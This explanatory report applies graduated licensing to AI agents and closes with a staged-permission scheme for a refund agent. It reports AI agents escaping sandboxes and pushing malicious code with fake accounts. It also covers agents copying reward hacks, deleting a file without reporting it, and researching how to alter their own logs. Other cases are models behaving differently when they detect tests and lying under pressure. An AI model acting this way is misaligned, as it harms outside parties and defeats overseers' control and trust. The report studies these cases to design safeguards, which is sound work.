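Memory can also make an agent worse, because it may keep applying a wrong note. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this decline "mis-evolution" and studies it in agents that expand their own memory. Even seeing another agent's bad work can have a lasting effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat on a task to pass an automated check. After seeing a teammate cheat successfully, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work.

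The third way to improve an agent is retraining, in which the developer changes the model's weights. The developer may use records of customers' work, but these may not include a particular firm's corrections. Customers then receive a new version, which may also differ in ways unrelated to their work.

There are few published figures on how much agents in ordinary use improve from their own work. If an agent's recorded error rate falls over several months, the cause could be better notes or a new version, but it could also be easier invoices or a clerk who checks less carefully.

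### What changes when a new version arrives

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

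Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that November and tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). A prediction based on the old version's record would have overestimated the new version's rate of violations by a factor of more than 12.

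The size of the problem depends on what the test counts. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic's O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, although they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. A firm that needs its agent to stay inside the sandbox would find this result less reassuring than the 3.1 per cent figure.

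A new version can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often lied when instructed to. Greater skill doesn't guarantee better behavior either. An AISI study described by CyberScoop found no relation between how capable models were and how often they cheated.

The differences are even larger when a firm switches to another model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

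| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google makes both, so a good record with one model is little evidence of how another will behave. The scenarios probably offer more opportunities to cheat than a typical day of processing invoices, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would cheat in an accounts office.

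A product's name doesn't always identify the model that handles a request. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers instead.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, could reduce how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. Rewriting an agent's instructions could therefore change its behaviour as much as a new version would.

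### One fault in many copies

Suppose 100 drivers each have a 1 in 100 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, and their mistakes are independent. Together they will average one mistake a day. Ten or more would make a mistake on the same day less than once in ten million days.

Now suppose a firm runs 100 copies of an invoice agent, and all of them misread a particular file format. If, on one day in 100, every copy receives one such file, the copies will also average one mistake a day. But all 100 mistakes will happen at once, after a long period without any. Real copies usually fall between these two cases, because they receive different work and most models choose their outputs partly at random.

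AI agents can go wrong in large groups, as a case from July 2026 shows. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them then joined the attack. The agents could influence each other, so this was more than the same fault occurring 700 times.

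Vaid tested that kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had passed the check, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching the first one did not stop it spreading. People also copy each other's bad habits, and the experiments did not include people, so they are not evidence that agents are more easily influenced than people.

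The shared fault may also be in the setting rather than the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

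Models from different developers can share a weakness too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the hacking test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

### Why one success may not predict the next

A supervisor who has watched a resident manage a difficult birth can reasonably expect them to manage an easy one. An AI model's abilities can be much less even. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Few mathematicians could do that, but the same model makes errors of judgement that a good researcher would probably avoid.

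*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes findings from Anthropic's report on one of its own models. In one exercise, 16 people used the model to work on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

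Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new or important. A person who knows a field well enough to review its literature can usually tell which ideas in it are new, so a supervisor who judged the model by its literature reviews could easily trust it too much.

A model's statements about a rule may also be a poor guide to whether it will follow the rule. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. People also break rules they can recite, which is one reason ten Cate wants supervisors to consider integrity as well as knowledge. But it would be very unusual for a trainee doctor to say that a procedure would injure the patient and then do it anyway.

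These examples do not directly compare models with people. A proper test would give both the same pairs of similar tasks and measure how well success on one task predicted success on the other.

Some qualities do carry over from one test to another. Besides cheating, Gray Swan measured how easily users could get models to help with chemical and biological weapons. Of three models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on all three measures, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Gemini 4 Neon. Results on one test can therefore help compare models, but three models are too few to show how much.

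### When a model recognises a test

A learner driver can see whether a parent is in the passenger seat, but an AI model has to infer from its input whether it is being tested. Small inconsistencies in made-up data can reveal a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often consider that they may be in a test, and warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

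Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what its models do. Its researchers examined models' internal activity during automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that this awareness appeared to shape a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

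The scores don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

Awareness also seems to be most common where the results matter most. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an earlier model called Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. This happened especially often in tests of whether it would resist being shut down, and in tasks that gave it a lot of autonomy. (The 29 per cent counts any such thought, so it isn't comparable with the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.)

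An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a firm. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 per cent of tasks when it treats the work as real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it thinks 80 per cent of its supervised tasks are tests, the firm will see about 5 violations in 250 tasks and estimate a violation rate of 2 per cent. Once the agent treats all its work as real, it will commit about 25 violations in the next 250 tasks.

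Believing that nothing is real could also make a model more willing to do harm. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Either the model did not accept this information or its belief about the test was not what led it to attack.

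Newer Claude models attacked less often in these simulations, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Awareness of the test could also explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the sandbox tests.

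Supervised work with real invoices should give an agent fewer clues that it is being evaluated than an invented test does. However, telling the agent that a clerk will check each payment could itself be a clue. People also behave differently when watched, as new drivers do with an examiner, so the difference between agents and people here is partly one of degree.

### Testing, replay and rollback

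A firm can learn things about an agent that a hospital could never learn about a resident, most obviously because it can run far more tests. Since September 2024, Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to make AI models misbehave, have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. A resident could not have that many conversations in a lifetime, and many of the tests would be too dangerous to try on patients.

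Testers can also give a model the same case again with one detail changed. Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only the label indicating whether it had been accepted. AISI similarly told Mythos 5 that its target was real. A supervisor who wonders whether a resident would have acted differently with a calmer patient can only guess, because the resident now remembers the case.

One replay is rarely enough, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in about 21 per cent of AISI's runs, and at that rate there is a 31 per cent chance that five replays would all miss the behaviour.

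Software can record everything an agent reads, writes and does, so people can look for problems long afterwards. After the four cases of unauthorised access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known cases again, but no others as serious.

Good records don't guarantee that anyone will find a problem. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four cases because it missed a set of tests with internet access. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

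Agents might also interfere with the records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its limits and deceived people. In five cases an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. METR compiled this list before its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. Logs are more reliable if the agent has no access to them.

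Developers can also correct a fault in every copy of an agent at once, whereas each new driver has to learn the same lesson separately. Waymo did this when it recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed school buses. Any corrected version then needs testing.

If a new version of an agent turns out worse, the developer can restore the old one exactly, because the old weights still exist. Anthropic still uses Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 to answer some requests, although it has released newer models. A medical resident who has picked up a bad habit can't revert to how they worked before.

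A firm that buys its agent from a supplier can go back to an earlier version only if the supplier keeps it available. The firm may also need to restore the agent's earlier notes and instructions, because the old model could behave differently with the new ones. The old version will still have its faults, and restoring it won't recover payments the new version has already sent.

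## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents, and which depend on human learning?

Limits on risky conditions, task-specific permissions and demotion carry over best, because they work even if the agent learns nothing and the threat of losing permissions doesn't change its behavior. A minimum time in each stage carries over worst, because it helps new drivers partly by giving them time to practise and mature, while time alone doesn't change an agent with fixed weights.

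Exposure limits work regardless of how the agent responds to them, and screening works if a test or record predicts later behaviour. Other safeguards depend on people improving with practice or caring about penalties, and a firm can't count on an agent to do either. The firm should therefore copy the parts of a human scheme that limit exposure or screen, and redesign or drop the rest.

| Safeguard | Verdict for AI agents | Strength of evidence |
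|---|---|---|
| Limits on risky conditions | Carries over | Strong for drivers; for agents, mainly reasoning |
| A supervisor who can intervene | Carries over in part | Several experiments show that people miss hidden faults |
| Permission by task | Carries over | Indirect |
| Minimum time in a stage | Useful only for gathering information or awaiting a better version | Indirect |
| Tests | Good for rejecting agents, weaker for approving them | Moderate |
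| Clean record with demotion | Demotion carries over; deterrence is unreliable | Reasoning for demotion; weak for deterrence |
| Expiry of permission | Carries over if changes trigger it | Strong that new versions differ; none on expiry rules |

No published trial seems to have compared agents that gained autonomy in stages with similar agents that did not, so every judgment here about which safeguards carry over rests partly on reasoning.

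### Limits on risky conditions

A night-time passenger limit works only if the driver obeys it, but software can enforce a limit on an agent. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the Policy feature runs outside the agent's code and checks each request before it reaches a tool. In an example from AWS's documentation, an agent can issue refunds only below $1,000.

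A firm needs limits per order and per day as well as per refund, because a rule that checks each refund separately would allow two refunds of $900 on the same order. Narrow limits require knowing which conditions are dangerous. New South Wales had crash records showing that late-night trips with several passengers were especially deadly, so it could ban those and little else. A firm with a new agent has no such records, so its first limits should be broad.

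### A supervisor who can intervene

A parent in the passenger seat sees the same road as the learner, but someone supervising an agent often sees only its finished work, where a fault may not be obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. The participants often missed hidden defects while feeling confident, but readily noticed faults that made a check fail.

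People can rescue an agent's work if they take over early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service at Alibaba, where 302 of 647 workers supervised an agent that handled simple chats. The paper compared chats in which a worker took over with similar chats that other workers handled from the start.

When monitoring software called in a worker because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, customer ratings and repeat contacts did not differ detectably. When the software called one in because the customer was already frustrated, repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points and ratings fell by 0.93 on a five-point scale. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, which they usually did earlier, ratings fell by only 0.52. Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not the type of takeover, so the frustrated customers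 may have had harder problems.

Asking people to check more often can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. People also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of individual permission requests but reject 39 per cent of plans. This may only be because plans give people more to disagree with, but a firm should probably reserve human review for a few decisions that reviewers have enough information to judge.

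### Permission by task

Hospitals entrust residents with one activity at a time, and the case for doing the same with agents is at least as strong because an agent's abilities can be very uneven. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permission for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse, and permission that is tighter and more open to change for high-stakes tasks.

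Firms can also widen a permission without noticing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts any change as a promotion if it lets the agent make a consequential request it could not make before, and requires each promotion to have its own evidence. By that definition, raising a payment limit, adding a tool, and dropping an approval step are all promotions.

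The drawback of granting permission separately for each task is that each task needs its own evidence. A firm that wants 300 error-free cases for each of ten tasks has to check 3,000. It can reduce the work by grouping tasks that use the same rules and tools, but it then has to assume that success at one predicts success at the others.

### What does waiting buy?

Delay gives a new driver time to practise and mature, and some evidence suggests that experience matters more than age, according to *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*.

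Delaying greater autonomy for an agent with fixed weights helps only if the firm gathers information or gets a better version in the meantime. An agent that handles 40 refunds in six months provides less evidence than one that handles 4,000 in a week. If the firm learns nothing and gets no better version while it waits, it only postpones the errors, much as graduated driver licensing (GDL) may have moved some fatal crashes from age 16 to age 18.

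Delaying an agent's promotion can give a firm time to learn more about the current version and time for a better one to arrive, but it is hard to get both benefits from the same delay. When a better version arrives, much of the information about the old one is out of date. A firm that expects a new version next month might sensibly postpone promotion, but it should save most of its checking for the new version.

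Some information needs calendar time, because customers take days to complain and some problems appear only at busy times of year. Software engineers already wait for this reason. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes an Amazon article in which a typical software release pauses for at least 12 hours after reaching its first group of regions. The system can also require a minimum number of uses, such as 100 requests, so that a period of low use does not count as a successful trial. Each stage of an agent's autonomy should likewise require both a minimum number of checked cases and enough time for mistakes to surface.

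### Tests

Tests suit agents well because a firm can repeat them cheaply and include dangerous situations. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing costs more than most firms can afford.

General tests may also miss the problem a firm cares about. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve AI models act as a company's purchasing assistant. Under a regulation covering purchases over $1,000, the models complied if they recommended a supplier with an environmental certificate. Across different wordings and fines, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, and standard benchmark scores did not predict which models would do well. When the instructions described the rule neutrally and mentioned a small fine, adding an urgent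 deadline cut every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less.

A firm should test an agent with the firm's own rules and under realistic pressure. If the agent fails, that is a good reason to hold it back, since the same failure could happen with a customer. A pass is weaker evidence that the agent is ready, because the test may have left out a situation in which it would fail.

### Deterrence and containment

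The threat of losing a licence can make drivers more careful, but this deterrence only works on someone who cares about the loss. Taking the licence away is a form of containment, which keeps a dangerous driver off the road whether or not they care.

Threatening an AI model with a fine can make it less likely to follow a rule. In the purchasing experiment, the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the rule required certification and the instructions mentioned no fine. It complied 34 per cent of the time when the instructions added a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit, and 100 per cent of the time when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Five other models complied every time, with or without the small fine.

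The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment does not test whether losing its own permissions would deter an agent. It does show that mentioning a weak penalty can make a model less likely to follow a rule. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can punish each other. Punishment raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents. But the agents tended to punish the players who contributed most, so the game is a poor test of how agents respond to fair penalties.

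An agent that minded losing its permissions might not be safer, because it would have a reason to hide its mistakes. Containment does not depend on the agent's motives. If an agent issues 200 refunds a day and gets 1 per cent wrong, withdrawing its permission a day sooner prevents about two errors. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly translates human penalties into restrictions on what language-model agents may do.

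Deterrence can still work on the people responsible for the agent. According to a law firm's analysis of American law in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), courts can't make software pay damages, so liability falls on its user, developer or operator. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority holds businesses as responsible for an agent as for an employee, and its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns of fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. A firm facing such fines has a strong reason to demote an agent promptly.

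Staged autonomy also requires a way to change or revoke an agent's permissions after granting them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems it surveyed let users do this, although most of the commercial agents it examined did.

### When should permission expire?

Entrustment in medicine can expire because doctors lose skills they don't use. An agent with fixed weights doesn't lose skills this way, so a year without handling refunds would not by itself make it worse at them. Its permission should expire when something relevant changes, such as its model, instructions, stored notes, tools or the kind of customer it deals with. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* applies much the same principle, requiring old evidence to fit the agent's new situation before it can support a promotion.

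A fixed expiry date is still a useful backstop, because a firm may not notice a change. A supplier could alter a tool without telling its customers, or fraudsters could find a new way to trick the agent.

### What if the agent does learn?

If memory or retraining reliably made agents better with practice, time in a supervised stage would be worth more than the verdict above allows.

But an agent can also learn the wrong lesson. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose stored memories mixed good and misleading examples, then gave them feedback that rewarded risky shortcuts. Over three rounds of tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 73.5 to 94.0 per cent with this feedback, and from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent without it. The researchers chose the memories to mislead, so these figures don't show how often memory makes agents worse in ordinary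 use. Still, a refund agent could easily get similar feedback, since customers will thank it for paying and complain when it refuses.

A firm can test whether its agent has learned anything useful by running one copy with the notes from the past three months and another without them on the same 300 new cases, then comparing their errors. If the copy with the notes makes fewer errors, the firm has measured a benefit from the supervised stage instead of inferring one from how long the stage lasted.

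### What if the agent behaves differently when unsupervised?

Good behaviour under supervision may not last once supervision ends. New drivers crash much more often once they drive alone, and some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

A firm can narrow the difference by giving the agent the same instructions at every stage and randomly choosing which cases to check, without telling the agent. This may not be enough, because the agent may pick up other clues.

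This objection weakens the case for screening, since a misleading record could lead a firm to promote the wrong agent, but a payment limit holds however the agent behaves. A firm can therefore use a good record to justify a modest expansion of the agent's authority, while keeping the possible loss small in case the record is misleading. The objection is a good reason not to remove the limits altogether, because the firm would then have no protection if the agent changed its behaviour.

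### A worked example: customer refunds

Suppose a British online shop wants an agent to handle refunds for customers who change their minds. Different legal rules apply to faulty goods, so the shop would count those cases separately. A manager has to approve each promotion of the agent to greater autonomy. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff check | Needed to move on |
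|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the case, order and refund policy, and recommend a decision | Every case; staff decide before seeing the recommendation | Pass the tests; 300 cases with no serious error |
| Drafting | Fill in the refund form and write the reply | Every draft, before submitting it | Another 300 cases with no serious error |
| Small refunds | Issue refunds of up to £25 and draft larger ones | Flagged refunds, 300 random ones per batch, and every draft | 600 drafts for £25 to £200 with no serious error |
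| Larger refunds | Issue refunds of up to £200 | Flagged refunds, 300 random ones per batch, and drafts over £200 | No further stage |

A serious error is a payment to the wrong person or of the wrong amount, a refund to an ineligible customer, a recommendation to refuse an eligible one, or a false statement to the customer. The agent is never allowed to refuse a refund itself, because a wrongful refusal could break consumer law, while a mistaken £25 refund costs the shop £25. False statements count as serious because courts and regulators have made businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

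The shop can adapt test scenarios from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026). In one, a customer demands far more than the agent may offer. In another, a comment on the case falsely claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. A third involves two similar customer accounts. The shop should add urgent requests and run each scenario 60 times. If the agent never failed, this would rule out failure rates above about 5 per cent.

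The shop plants some errors in the drafts to see whether staff notice them. If staff catch only half of the planted errors, the shop counts 300 apparently clean drafts as 150.

For small refunds, payment software limits each refund to £25, allows one refund per order and caps the total across all copies of the agent at £1,000 a day. The first batch is 600 refunds, matching the number of cases checked so far. If the error rate were 0.5 per cent, the highest rate not ruled out, the shop could expect three wrong refunds, costing up to £75 in total.

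Staff handle flagged cases, such as urgent requests and customers who say someone promised them a refund, before any money is paid out. They also check 300 random refunds from each batch after payment, which gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error if 1 in 100 refunds is wrong. They can't rely on complaints, because a customer who gets too much money has little reason to report it. Only checked refunds count as evidence, so the next batch is 900 refunds rather than 1,200.

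*trajectory-judge* (2026) provides a useful checklist for a refund agent, which must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and pay exactly the authorised amount. A correct payment still counts as an error if the agent never verified the customer.

The shop waits at least seven days before counting a batch, so that customers with problems have time to return. One repeat contact does not prove a mistake, since 43 per cent of chats in the Alibaba study led to another contact within a week. The shop should compare the agent's repeat-contact rate with the rate for refunds handled by staff.

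An agent's good record with £20 refunds is weak evidence that it can handle £200 ones, which attract more determined fraudsters. The agent therefore qualifies to issue larger refunds based on its drafts of them. Its first batch is limited to 75 refunds, so the expected loss is £75 if its error rate is at the limit.

When a checker records a serious error, the software immediately demotes the agent to drafting. If the agent has obeyed an instruction hidden in a case or used the wrong customer's account, it goes back to reading instead. A manager doesn't need to approve the demotion, because a mistaken one takes up only some extra staff time.

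If the shop does not change the agent, the error stays in the count. One error in 600 checked cases raises the highest error rate the shop cannot rule out from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, and it would take about 350 more cases without an error to bring it back to 0.5. If the shop changes the agent to fix the fault, it treats the changed agent as a new version.

The payment software accepts refunds only from the approved version of the model, so an unannounced update automatically returns the agent to drafting refunds. If the old version is still available, it can keep issuing refunds while the shop tests the new one.

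The new version repeats the tests and then makes recommendations on 300 past cases for which the shop knows the right answers. The shop must first remove any notes that reveal those answers. This step can replace the reading stage because the agent doesn't affect customers during that stage, and it takes hours instead of the weeks that reading takes. The new version then drafts 300 current cases and, after that, issues small refunds, starting again with a batch of 600. The shop also repeats the tests and the past cases after it rewrites the agent's instructions or changes its returns policy.

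Tests of an updated agent should compare it with the earlier version on several measures, because an update can improve one and worsen another. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a new training reward led a customer-support agent to make fewer false statements, but its replies matched the right intent less often. A company that counted only false statements would have promoted that version without noticing the drop in intent matching.
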